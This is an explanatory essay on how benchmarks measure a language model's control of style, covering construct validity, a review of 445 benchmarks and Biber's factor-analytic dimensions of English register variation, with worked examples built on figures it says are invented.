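# Style-control benchmarks and the dimensions of register variation

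## What does a style-control benchmark measure, and what would make it valid?

A style-control benchmark tests how well a language model can change the style of a text on request. The tester gives the model a passage, asks for a more formal, politer or funnier version, and measures how much that quality has changed. Corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of real texts, has for decades measured which features of human writing vary together. Its findings provide independent evidence on whether the qualities these benchmarks test are distinct, and therefore on what we can infer about a model from its score.

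### From a request to a verdict

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that can handle requests roughly like "make this more formal but no harder to read". It measures four attributes of a text, each with its own formula. For formality, it uses the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which depends on the mix of parts of speech and is higher for texts with many nouns and few pronouns. For reading difficulty, it uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with sentence length and the number of syllables per word. The other two attributes are variety of vocabulary and text length. The benchmark rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1, using the range found in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses.

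The requested level is a point on these scales, which a template turns into words. If a passage starts at 0.4 on formality and 0.5 on reading difficulty, a target of 0.7 and 0.5 means "more formal, equally hard to read". An increase in formality of less than 0.2 becomes "slightly more formal", one of 0.2 to 0.5 becomes "more formal", and one of more than 0.5 becomes "much more formal".

Now suppose the model returns a version that scores 0.6 on formality and 0.7 on reading difficulty. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output, √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Chang and colleagues divide this error into two parts:

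- Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, as a share of the change requested. The text fell 0.1 short of a requested 0.3, which gives 0.33.
- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to the request, as a share of the distance the text actually moved. The text drifted 0.2 on reading difficulty and moved about 0.28 in all, which gives 0.71.

The drift in reading difficulty is a side effect, a change in an attribute that the user did not ask to change. The real benchmark first sorts the values into the bins that "slightly" and "much" imply, so that a vague word does not lower a model's score. Averages over many passages and targets then support a conclusion about how reliably the model's output moves to the level that the user asked for. This is the model's controllability, which Chang and colleagues call steerability.

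Each step involves a choice that could have gone differently. For instance, "no harder to read" permits an easier text, but the distance formula penalises movement in either direction. A reader may also find a text formal because it avoids slang or keeps a respectful distance, and the formality score has no term for either. People tend to overlook these choices once they have a number. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as a model's capabilities. Someone who wants a formal letter cares about its proportion of nouns only as a sign that the letter will suit its recipient.

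### Register, genre and style

The word "style" is also a problem, because linguists and language technologists use it differently. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat the three terms as three perspectives on the same texts.

A register is a variety of language that belongs to a situation of use, and its typical features serve the purposes of that situation. Biber and Conrad give the example of friends talking on the way to a restaurant. The friends often say "I" and "you" and ask one another questions because they are together and discussing their own lives. A news reporter addresses no particular person and seldom has reason to mention private feelings, so news reports contain few of these features. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns, so an analyst has to count across many texts and cannot rely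 on a single telltale word. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of experimental medical articles.

Genre concerns the conventions that shape a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once. Style, in Biber and Conrad's sense, involves the same sort of recurring features as register, but they reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than the needs of the situation.

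Biber and Conrad also insist that the situation comes first. People use pronouns and questions because they are conversing with someone. A request such as "make this more formal" starts instead from a property of the language and leaves out the reader and the occasion. The model has to guess both, and two good writers might guess differently.

Linguists don't all distinguish register, genre and style in the same way. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, treats register and genre as two perspectives on the same texts, and reserves style for an individual's use of language in a particular text. He points out that "conversation" can name a register or a genre, and that a brochure can have a "conversational" style. Biber used "genre" in his 1980s work and later preferred "register" as the general term. Formality is especially hard to classify. Lee refers to a formal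 register, but also suggests that formality may be the most fundamental property of a text's style.

Language technology defines style more loosely still. In text style transfer, the task is to rewrite a text in another style while keeping its content. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Text Style Transfer* that the field usually defines style by whatever labels a collection of texts carries. These may mark formality, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), political slant or the writer's gender. Hu and colleagues concede that sentiment is a doubtful example of style, because turning a favourable review into a hostile one changes what it says. Content can also affect the label when researchers want to study wording alone. Most people love pizza, so a review that mentions it is likely to be positive before its author makes any stylistic choice.

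Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, classify the two most popular labels by linguistic criteria and conclude that sentiment is closer to content and formality is closer to register. That seems right for most uses, though Lee's hesitation shows that the classification of formality is open to dispute. "Style attribute" is a neutral name for any quality of writing that a tester asks a model to vary, however a linguist would classify it. The attributes on a benchmark's list may therefore be different kinds of thing.

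### Constructs and validity

Formality, like depression, cannot be measured directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a depression questionnaire to explain how psychologists deal with this problem. Depression is the construct, the quality the test is meant to measure, and the patient's total on the questionnaire is the score. Construct validity, an idea the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, is the degree to which the score measures the construct it is named after.

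Two kinds of evidence bear on it directly. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, patients with high totals should also get high ratings from a clinician or score high on another depression scale. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs do not simply rise and fall together. If the totals rose and fell with the patients' reading ability, the questionnaire would partly be measuring reading ability.

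Two scales can have discriminant validity even if their scores correlate. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so scores on a good depression scale and a good anxiety scale should correlate somewhat. The psychologist needs some idea of how strongly the two conditions correlate in people before deciding that the scales correlate too strongly.

The Beck Depression Inventory, the questionnaire that Alaa and colleagues discuss, also combines several things in a single total. A 1982 study found that it covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria of the time well, two only in part, and agitation not at all. In 1997 another group used factor analysis, which finds items that rise and fall together, on the answers of depressed inpatients and found two dimensions, one psychological and one bodily. Two patients with equal totals could therefore be unwell in rather different ways.

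Alaa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, treating the model as the patient and the benchmark as the questionnaire. In a small demonstration, they matched questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, to real patient notes that required the same knowledge. GPT-4 answered 71 percent of the exam questions correctly but only 28 percent of the matched cases. Llama 3 scored 54 and 48 percent, so anyone choosing between the two models by exam score would have picked the one that did worse on the notes. The matching was rough, however, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

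Kearns raises the hope that many imperfect benchmarks of one ability will together estimate it better than any single one. Combining them helps when their errors differ, but not when every test of formality leaves out the same part of it. Kearns also reports that when researchers apply ordinary factor models to large tables of benchmark results, the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. A high score for control of formality might likewise depend a good deal on general skill at following instructions.

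### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers to see how often benchmark makers attend to any of this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Each paper had one reviewer, who coded it against a list of questions about the phenomenon (their word for the construct), the task, the scoring and the claims.

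Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the same term has several competing definitions or no clear one. In 61.2 percent of papers, the phenomenon combined several parts. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, 35.2 percent compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

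The percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed 53.7 percent of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, barely more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Bean and colleagues correct for chance with a statistic that, for a yes-or-no question, equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so that 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.07 for this question, 0.31 for whether a paper addressed validity, and a moderate 0.52 on average over all 30 questions. The low agreement on definitions makes the 78.2 percent figure unreliable, but it may also show that experts can read the same paper and differ over whether it contains a definition.

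Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist for the makers of new benchmarks.

| Recommendation | What the makers should do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise working definition, state what it excludes, and measure any sub-components separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills that affect the score; check the influence of format rules and automatic scoring |
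| Build a representative dataset | Sample items from the whole range of the task, verify their quality, and vary the wording |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Document what comes from older datasets and compare results with the original |
| Prepare for contamination | Test whether models met the items in training, and keep some items back |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the sample size, report uncertainty, and describe any human raters |
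| Analyse errors | Study common failures and check whether they follow something other than the phenomenon |
| Justify validity | Explain the choice of task and scoring, and compare the benchmark with others of its kind |

They do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, and suggest that benchmark authors publish the completed list and explain any items they skipped. The first two rows matter most for style control, but they are also the hardest to follow because they assume we know how to separate one attribute from another.

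### Two ways for a style benchmark to go wrong

A benchmark may use one name for several distinct features. "Formality" could cover noun-heavy sentences, the absence of slang and a respectful distance from the reader, and a model might manage one of these without the others. Its score would then depend on which features the scoring formula counts. If the formula counts nouns but not slang, a model that adds nouns would look more controllable than it is, while a model that removes slang and changes little else would get no credit for a change that most readers would notice.

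A benchmark may also treat two attributes as independent when human writing ties them together. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their attributes may be correlated in the texts that models learn from, but regard each as "independently manipulable in theory" because the formulas count different things. The formulas do allow this, since an editor could replace pronouns with short nouns without lengthening the sentences, but people who write formally may not do so. If formal prose is nearly always harder to read, then few people write text that is "more formal but no harder to read", and a shortfall on that request may reflect its difficulty as much as a weakness of the model. A model asked for text that is "more formal and harder to read" would look good on two attributes for what is largely one change.

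A tester can't detect either fault from the model's scores alone. Detecting them takes evidence from human texts, such as the results of multidimensional analysis, Douglas Biber's method of finding which linguistic features rise and fall together across registers. A human baseline, the same measurement on texts written by people, would also help by showing how far a competent writer can raise formality before the text becomes harder to read. Bean and colleagues found some kind of human baseline in 32.4 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed, and their reviewers agreed on that question four times out of five.

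## Which dimensions has corpus linguistics found in register variation?

Douglas Biber developed multidimensional analysis in the 1980s to describe how speech differs from writing. Other linguists had already argued that single features don't distinguish registers well, because registers differ in sets of features that occur together. In 1982 Wallace Chafe proposed two scales based on such sets. One ran from integrated language, with many participles, attributive adjectives and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"), to fragmented language, which joins clauses with words like "and". In *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, a memoir of the method, Biber (2014) recalls that Chafe put these sets together by intuition. Biber's innovation was to derive such sets from counts of features, using factor analysis.

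Douglas Biber began by counting features by hand. In 1983 his supervisor told him about electronic collections of texts, and he wrote a program that identified grammatical features automatically. His first studies used 41 features, and he expanded the list to 67 for the 1988 book that most linguists regard as the founding study. Researchers still use that list. For example, *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compares the writing of models and people on the same 67 features.

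### The texts and the features

*Drift and the Evolution of English Style* (Biber and Finegan, 1989) summarises Biber's 1988 study, which used 481 texts of contemporary British English, totalling about 960,000 words. The texts covered 23 registers, from academic prose and press reportage to conversation and radio broadcasts. Most came from the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus of writing and the London-Lund corpus of speech. *Dimensions of English*, a University of Bamberg teaching page on the study, explains that Biber added personal and professional letters because neither corpus contained any.

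The 67 features fall into 16 categories, including tense, pronouns, questions, passives, subordinate clauses, modal verbs and negation. A program can find some features, such as contractions, by their form. For others it needs a list of words, as with Biber's "private verbs", which are verbs of thought, feeling and perception such as "think", "hope" and "see". Other features depend on grammar, such as the missing "that" in "I think he went".

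Biber's program isn't available to the wider research community, but he printed its counting rules in an appendix to the book. According to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, the linguist Andrea Nini used those rules to reproduce the program's functions.

Longer texts contain more of almost everything, so Biber converted the counts to rates per thousand words. A 2,000-word conversation with 50 contractions and a 400-word letter with 10 both have a rate of 25. Average word length and the type/token ratio, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is, are measured on their own scales.

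### Factor analysis, starting from a table of correlations

The results fill a table with 481 rows, one for each text, and 67 columns, one for each feature. The analyst then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, 2,211 in all. If a correlation is near 1, texts with more of one feature tend to have more of the other. If it is near −1, they tend to have less of the other, and if it is 0, there is no tendency either way.

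Nobody can take in 2,211 correlations at a glance. A small table with invented figures shows the sort of pattern to look for.

| | Contractions | Private verbs | Nouns | Past tense | Third-person pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 1 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Private verbs | 0.72 | 1 | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Nouns | −0.63 | −0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Past tense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Third-person pronouns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |

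Contractions and private verbs rise together, and nouns fall as they rise. Past tense verbs and third-person pronouns also rise together, but they have nothing to do with the other three features. Factor analysis accounts for each group with a factor, an unobserved quantity that varies from text to text. In the simplest case, the model for each feature is:

standardised count = loading × factor + remainder

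The loading is a fixed number that measures how closely the feature follows the factor. The remainder covers whatever affects that feature alone. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two features is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for contractions, 0.8 for private verbs and −0.7 for nouns reproduce the correlations in the first group exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72, 0.9 × −0.7 is −0.63, and 0.8 × −0.7 is −0.56. Real correlations never fit exactly, so the software looks for the loadings that come closest.

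*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) mentions principal components analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, as a technique for finding such dimensions. According to the lecture slides *Factor Analysis and Multidimensional Analysis*, factor analysis models only the variation that features share and leaves the variation unique to each feature in a remainder term, which principal components analysis lacks. Factor analysis therefore suits Biber's purpose, because he wanted to know which features vary together.

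### Rotation and the cut-off

The correlations don't fully determine the loadings. Suppose we plot the five features, using each feature's loading on the first factor as its horizontal position and its loading on the second as its vertical position. Contractions lie at (0.9, 0) and past tense verbs at (0, 0.9). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, contractions get loadings of about 0.64 on both factors, while past tense verbs get −0.64 on one and 0.64 on the other. With two uncorrelated factors, we find the correlation between two features by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the two products, here 0.64 × −0.64 plus 0.64 × 0.64. The sum is still 0, and all the other correlations in the table stay the same.

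Both solutions therefore fit the data equally well, but the original is much easier to interpret because each feature belongs to one factor. Analysts position the axes to make the factors as easy to interpret as possible, a step called rotation. Some rotation methods keep the axes at right angles, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Biber used Promax, which allows other angles, so the factors can be correlated.

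After rotation, every feature still loads on every factor, but most loadings are small. When interpreting a factor, Biber disregarded loadings with an absolute value below 0.35. Some features passed this cut-off on two factors. For instance, present tense verbs load at 0.86 on the first factor and −0.47 on the second. The usual lists assign such a feature only to the factor on which it loads more strongly.

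### How a factor gets its name

The statistics yield lists of features with their loadings, and the analyst has to name the factors. Biber explains how to do this in his chapter *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (1988). He assumes that features occur together because they serve the same communicative functions, so the analyst looks for the function that most of the features on a list share. Biber calls an interpreted factor a dimension.

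On the second factor, for instance, the strongest features are past tense verbs and third-person pronouns, followed by the perfect ("had gone") and verbs of speaking such as "say" and "explain". These are all useful for telling a story about other people, so Biber interpreted the factor as narrative.

He then checked each interpretation against the registers. Every kind of fiction in the corpus scores well above every other register on the second dimension, which supports the name "narrative". The name would have been a bad one if fiction had landed in the middle. The check is useful but lenient, because several names might fit the same order of registers. Choosing a name takes judgement, although another researcher can repeat the calculation that produces the loadings.

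### Calculating a dimension score

A dimension score shows where a single text lies on a dimension. Biber introduces the idea in another chapter, *Textual relations in speech and writing* (1988), with a simple sum: a text's score on the second factor might be 23 past tense verbs plus 50 third-person pronouns plus 10 perfect verbs, and so on. A plain sum has a drawback, however. Common features vary by larger amounts than rare ones and would dominate the total. Biber and Finegan therefore standardise each rate first:

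z = (rate in the text − mean rate in the corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the corpus

The standard deviation measures how widely the texts in the corpus spread around the mean. A z of 1 means that the text lies one standard deviation above the mean, whether the feature is common or rare. The score is then:

dimension score = sum of z for features with positive loadings − sum of z for features with negative loadings

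The example below uses a 500-word letter and four features from the first dimension. Its corpus means and standard deviations are invented round numbers, not Biber's.

| Feature | Loading | Count | Per 1,000 words | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | positive | 15 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Private verbs | positive | 14 | 28 | 20 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Nouns | negative | 90 | 180 | 200 | 40 | −0.5 |
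| Prepositions | negative | 44 | 88 | 100 | 20 | −0.6 |

The score is 1.0 + 0.8 − (−0.5) − (−0.6), or 2.9. The letter is more involved than the average text because it has more contractions and private verbs and fewer nouns and prepositions. A full calculation would use all 28 features of the dimension.

Suppose an editor writes out every contraction in the letter and changes nothing else. The z for contractions drops from 1.0 to −0.5, and the score falls to 1.4, ignoring the few extra words. This halves the letter's distance from the average. With 28 features the effect would be proportionately smaller, but a writer can still move a score by changing one feature a lot or many features a little.

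The formula does not use the size of a feature's loading, so private verbs, which load at 0.96 on the first factor, count as much as prepositions at the end of a clause ("Where did you get it from?"), which load at 0.43. Nieth and colleagues instead describe the calculation as a combination that uses the weights Biber published, which would give the same text a different score.

The score also depends on the reference corpus. A score of zero means "average for these texts", so a corpus with more conversation would make the same letter look less involved. Some researchers use the means of their own corpus. The textbook unit *Conversation and speech in American English*, for instance, calculates its means from 125 texts of conversation, public speech and academic prose. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same means and standard deviations.

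Feature rates are also less reliable in short texts. In a 100-word message, one extra contraction raises the rate by 10 per thousand words, which is half a standard deviation in the example. Nieth and colleagues treat the features as stable from about 400 tokens (roughly words), which is longer than many passages that people ask a model to rewrite.

To place a whole register on a dimension, the analyst averages the scores of its texts.

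### The first five dimensions

The table lists the main features of the first five dimensions and the registers at each end, taken from the loadings and charts that the University of Bamberg reproduces.

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it | Highest registers | Lowest registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational | Private verbs, missing "that", contractions, present tense, "you" and "I" | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, attributive adjectives | Telephone and face-to-face conversations | Official documents, academic prose, press reportage |
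| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect verbs, verbs of speaking | None | All kinds of fiction | Broadcasts, writing on hobbies, official documents |
| 3. Elaborated versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations, paired words such as "economic and social" | Adverbs, especially of time and place | Official documents, professional letters | Broadcasts, telephone conversations |
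| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", "must" and "should", "if", verbs such as "urge" | None | Professional letters, editorials | Broadcasts, press reviews |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | None | Academic prose, official documents | Telephone and face-to-face conversations, romance fiction |

The direction of a scale is a convention that varies between studies. Biber and Finegan reversed the first dimension so that informational texts scored high. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) put situation-dependent reference at the positive end of the third dimension, where elaborated reference falls in Biber's loadings. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check the direction of each scale.

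The third dimension concerns how a text identifies the things it mentions. In one example from the University of Bamberg, an official report on dental examinations specifies a group of candidates with the clause "321 of whom were approved", which readers can understand from the text alone. In another, a football commentator says the ball has gone out of play "just below us here", which makes full sense only to someone who can see or picture the ground.

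The features that raise a text's score on the fifth dimension are mostly passives, which emphasize the thing acted upon and often omit the actor. Biber and Finegan chose the label "abstract" because that thing is typically inanimate and often an abstract concept. Academic prose scores highest, followed by official documents.

### Involved versus informational writing

The first dimension is by far the largest, with 23 features that raise the score and five that lower it. "I don't think she'll mind if we're a bit late" scores higher than "Late arrival at the party is unlikely to cause offence to the host". The first sentence has three contractions, two first-person pronouns, a private verb and a missing "that", all of which raise its score. The second has none of these, and its four nouns and attributive adjective lower its score.

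On the involved side, "you" and questions address another person directly, while private verbs and words such as "really" and "totally" convey the speaker's thoughts and feelings. Contractions and omitted "that"s shorten what the speaker has to say, and a pronoun such as "it" or a bare "do" ("You did that?") replaces a more specific expression. On the informational side, nouns, prepositions and adjectives pack more content into each clause, and long words and a varied vocabulary indicate more exact word choice.

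Biber and Finegan conclude that the dimension combines the purpose of the communication, which may be to convey information or to interact with someone, with the time available to produce it. A writer can plan and revise, but a speaker in conversation has to produce the next sentence at once. Purpose and time usually go together, since people seldom convey dense information in real time, and writers who can revise at leisure are often writing to inform.

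The registers in the middle show the separate effects of purpose and production time. Spontaneous speeches are fairly informational, but speakers compose them on the spot, and they score between 15 and 20, compared with about 35 for private conversation. Personal letters score similarly because the writer has time to revise but is addressing a friend. Academic prose and press reportage score around −15, and official documents score even lower.

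The dimension doesn't simply separate speech from writing, since the letters score far above radio broadcasts, which are spoken but lie slightly below zero. Biber sometimes describes it as a contrast between "oral" and "literate" language, and reports that a similar contrast has emerged as the first dimension in nearly all later studies, including those of other languages.

### Overt expression of persuasion

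The fourth dimension is much smaller, with six features that all have positive loadings: infinitives (0.76), the prediction modals "will", "would" and "shall" (0.54), suasive verbs (0.49), conditional clauses with "if" or "unless" (0.47), the necessity modals "must", "should" and "ought" (0.46), and split auxiliaries, where an adverb comes between an auxiliary and its verb (0.44). Suasive verbs, such as "ask", "insist", "propose", "recommend" and "urge", express an attempt to bring something about.

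A business letter might contain the sentence "You must reply by Friday if we are to proceed, and I would urge you to accept". Its 17 words include five of the six kinds of feature. The writer uses the modals "must" and "would" to say what is necessary or what would happen, the "if" clause to set a condition, and the suasive verb "urge" to press the reader to act. Biber interprets such features as marking a speaker's or writer's own viewpoint, or an assessment of how likely or advisable something is, offered to persuade someone.

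Professional letters and editorials score highest, at roughly 2 to 3. The letters' high score makes sense, since people write them largely to obtain things and set conditions. Romance fiction comes next, presumably because its characters spend much of their time on what they will, would or must do. Academic prose scores lower, just below zero.

The dimension measures only overt persuasion. Press reviews have the second-lowest score, about −3, although reviewers want to convince readers that a book is good or bad. They can do this with description and evaluative adjectives, which the dimension doesn't count. A text can therefore make an argument and still score low because it lacks these six markers.

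The persuasion dimension also excludes some modal verbs. "Can", "could", "may" and "might" load at 0.37 on the fourth factor but at 0.50 on the first, so Biber counts them towards involvement. Changing "you must reconsider" to "you might reconsider" therefore makes a text less persuasive and more involved by his measure, though most readers would not describe the change that way.

Scores on the fourth dimension span about seven points from the highest register to the lowest, compared with more than fifty on the first, largely because the first adds up 28 features that tend to move together and the fourth only six. A three-point difference is therefore minor on the first dimension and large on the fourth, so a tester has to rescale the scores to compare changes on the two.

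### The sixth dimension and the discarded seventh

The sixth factor consists mainly of clauses with "that", as in "he knew that the oil was leaking" and "I'm happy that I beat you", together with "this" or "that" before a noun. Because such clauses let a speaker add detail while talking, Biber interpreted the factor as elaboration of information in real time, or "on-line". These features are typical of speeches, prepared or spontaneous, in which the speaker has information to convey but limited time to condense it into noun phrases.

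Only one feature reached the cut-off on the seventh factor, the verbs "seem" and "appear", with a loading of exactly 0.35. Downtoners, words that weaken a claim, fell just short at 0.33. Biber suggested that the factor might reflect academic hedging, the habit of qualifying a claim. But one feature can't show which features vary together, and he compared registers on only six dimensions. The University of Bamberg notes that many studies also leave out the sixth, because it too has few features and is hard to interpret. Nieth and colleagues and Milička and colleagues both keep it, so six is now the usual number in research on language models.

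### The dimensions can correlate

Biber's dimensions can correlate with one another, because the Promax rotation used to derive them allows factors to correlate. The word "dimension" suggests otherwise, since length, width and height can vary independently. Janicijevic (2026), in *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, calls Biber's dimensions "orthogonal", which in statistics means uncorrelated, and even Biber and Finegan refer to "three independent dimensions". Such descriptions are wrong as statistical claims, though reasonable if they mean only that the dimensions are distinct enough to deserve separate names.

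Some of the dimensions are correlated across registers. Official documents are the most informational register on the first dimension, the most elaborated on the third and the second most abstract on the fifth. Telephone conversations are the most involved on the first, the second most situation-dependent on the third and the least abstract on the fifth. If a text is highly informational, one can therefore make a fair guess at its scores on the third and fifth dimensions.

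Biber and Finegan traced English essays, fiction and letters over four centuries and found that all three had become more involved, less elaborated and less abstract. The genres changed at different rates, but on each dimension they moved overall towards the features of speech.

But the correlation is far from perfect. Professional letters lie near zero on the first dimension and have the second-highest score on the third, after official documents, because a business letter has to be precise about what it refers to while addressing a particular person. Broadcasts also lie close to zero on the first dimension but have by far the lowest score on the third. A single scale from speech-like to writing-like would not capture either pattern.

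Some of the overlap between dimensions comes from the features themselves. Adverbs load at 0.42 on the first factor and −0.46 on the third, so texts with many adverbs tend to be both involved and situation-dependent, even though adverbs count only toward the third score. The word lists also overlap. *Conversation and speech in American English* lists "agree", "insist" and "suggest" as both verbs of speaking and suasive verbs, so adding "she insisted" to a story raises its scores for both narrative and persuasion.

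A rotation that kept the factors uncorrelated would not entirely solve the problem, because a dimension score is a simple sum of standardised rates, and two such sums can correlate even if the underlying factors do not. The correlation can also differ between collections of texts, so researchers have to measure it in the kind of text they are studying, such as news articles. Two dimensions might correlate strongly across all 23 registers, where the contrast between conversation and official documents affects both, but only weakly among novels.

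### Counts of features and the impressions of readers

The psychologist John Carroll applied factor analysis to prose in 1960, before Biber. In *Vectors of Prose Style*, he reasoned that if psychologists could study people's "personalities" this way, they could do the same for samples of writing. He analyzed 150 passages of 300 words each and found six main "vectors". Biber credits Carroll's study with showing him that factor analysis could find sets of features that linguists had until then proposed on theoretical grounds.

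Carroll's vectors combined counts of linguistic features with subjective judgements of the passages, so they could show which counts went with which impressions. Biber's 1988 factor analysis used only measurements of the text, 67 features in all. His dimensions therefore describe how texts differ in grammar and vocabulary, but the analysis contains no evidence of how involved, abstract or persuasive a reader would find those texts.

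Milička and colleagues write that later research has shown that the dimensions match our intuitive perceptions of how genres differ. This is encouraging, but it concerns differences between whole genres, and almost anyone would expect a phone call to be more involved than a legal document. It doesn't show whether a reader would notice the difference between two versions of a letter that score 2.9 and 1.4.

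In some cases, a count is also likely to differ from a reader's impression. The list of private verbs in *Conversation and speech in American English* includes "demonstrate", "indicate", "prove" and "show", so "The results demonstrate" raises a text's score for involvement, although few readers would call it chatty. Likewise, "The onions were chopped and the pan was heated" scores as abstract because of its two passives, although it describes concrete actions.

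Humorous writing, one of Biber's 23 registers, is close to the middle of English prose by his counts. It scores within about a point of zero, the corpus average, on the second through fifth dimensions, and it is mildly informational on the first.

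## Which style attributes do benchmarks test, and do they match those dimensions?

Most benchmark makers base their style attributes on what people want from a chatbot, on a language model's suggestions, or on what they can score automatically. They seldom choose attributes by studying how registers differ. Some of the attributes overlap with Biber's dimensions, but none matches a dimension exactly.

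### Where the attributes come from

In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could vary the intensity of five attributes by degrees, one attribute at a time. They justified the test with examples of use: concise writing, emotion in a chat and clear explanation. They were appealing to user demand, but plausible examples are weaker evidence of demand than a record of what people request.

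Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a record in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. Drawing on earlier studies, they sort the preferences that people put into prompts into five groups: format, tone, audience, length and content. Their examples of tone include "funny", "professional" and "enthusiastic", and they describe users who ask for a draft to be "less formal" or "more concise". This is some evidence that users want to control formality, humour and length. But many of the listed preferences, such as "explain to a 5-year-old" or "for domain experts", describe a situation rather than a quality of the text. They specify the reader, which is where Biber and Conrad think an account of register should begin.

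*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that covers language features, sentiment and personality. Each domain has targets at three levels of specificity. In language features, for example, one general target is to increase redundancy. The corresponding second-level target is to paraphrase a point immediately after making it, and the third-level target is to include the characters "(i.e.," in the answer. Xu and colleagues based the levels on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it does so, and the physical machinery involved.

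Each level of each domain has eight targets, for a total of 72. A language model proposed the candidates, and annotators kept only those they unanimously approved for plausibility, clarity and user intent, so the list rests on intuition. At the third level, Xu and colleagues told the model to propose rare markers, "unlikely to appear naturally without explicit instruction". Linguists who study register look instead for features that recur throughout a text because they suit its purpose. Adding a marker such as "(i.e.," to a love letter or a tax form doesn't change its register, so the third level tests whether a model follows an exact instruction and is weak evidence of its control of style.

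Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, seem to have chosen formality mainly for convenience. They wanted to know which outputs a user can get from a model at all, and their method works for any attribute whose score has an upper and a lower limit. Besides formality, they tested whether a model can produce an odd or even number, a string of a given length, and a sentence with a given average word length, which is one of Biber's 67 features. They also give formality and sentence length as an example of unrelated attributes, but they do not test this assumption.

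*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses the procedure closest to Biber's for selecting styles. Its benchmark tests whether a chatbot can work out from a user's messages which style of answer the user prefers. Language models proposed candidate styles, and people pruned the list to 112. An LLM judge, a language model that scores texts, then rated 10,000 chatbot responses on every candidate. Spohn and colleagues dropped 24 candidates on which nearly all responses received similar ratings. They applied principal components analysis to the correlations among the remaining 88, rotated the result, and kept ten components. They named each component after the qualities that loaded most strongly on it, such as "persuasive", "elaborate", "casual" and "gentle".

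This resembles multidimensional analysis, but Spohn and colleagues used a judge model's ratings of chatbot texts, whereas Biber counted features in texts by people. "Playful", for instance, loads at 0.64 on the "casual" component. Playful answers may share features with casual ones, or the judge may tend to give both labels to the same answers, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The rotation also forced the components to be uncorrelated. Even so, Spohn and colleagues have evidence that their ten qualities differ from one another, at least as the judge rates them.

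The same analysis, applied to users' prompts, produced no separate component for formality. "Formal" shares a component with "dry" and "neutral", at the opposite end from "enthusiastic" and "colloquial". The judge apparently rated prompts as formal when they were unemotional.

### How the benchmarks score an attribute

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare texts and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. From these ratings they calculated how wide a range of intensity a model covers, how well the intensity follows the requested level, and how consistent it is. An Elo rating places a text only relative to the others in the pool, so no fixed rating marks a text as formal.

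In SteerEval, GPT-4.1 mini grades each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it expresses the target, whether it addresses the question, and how fluent it is. SteerEval combines the grades with a harmonic mean, which penalises a single low grade heavily, so a model can't make up for missing the target by writing fluently. An answer with grades of 1, 4 and 4 has an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2.

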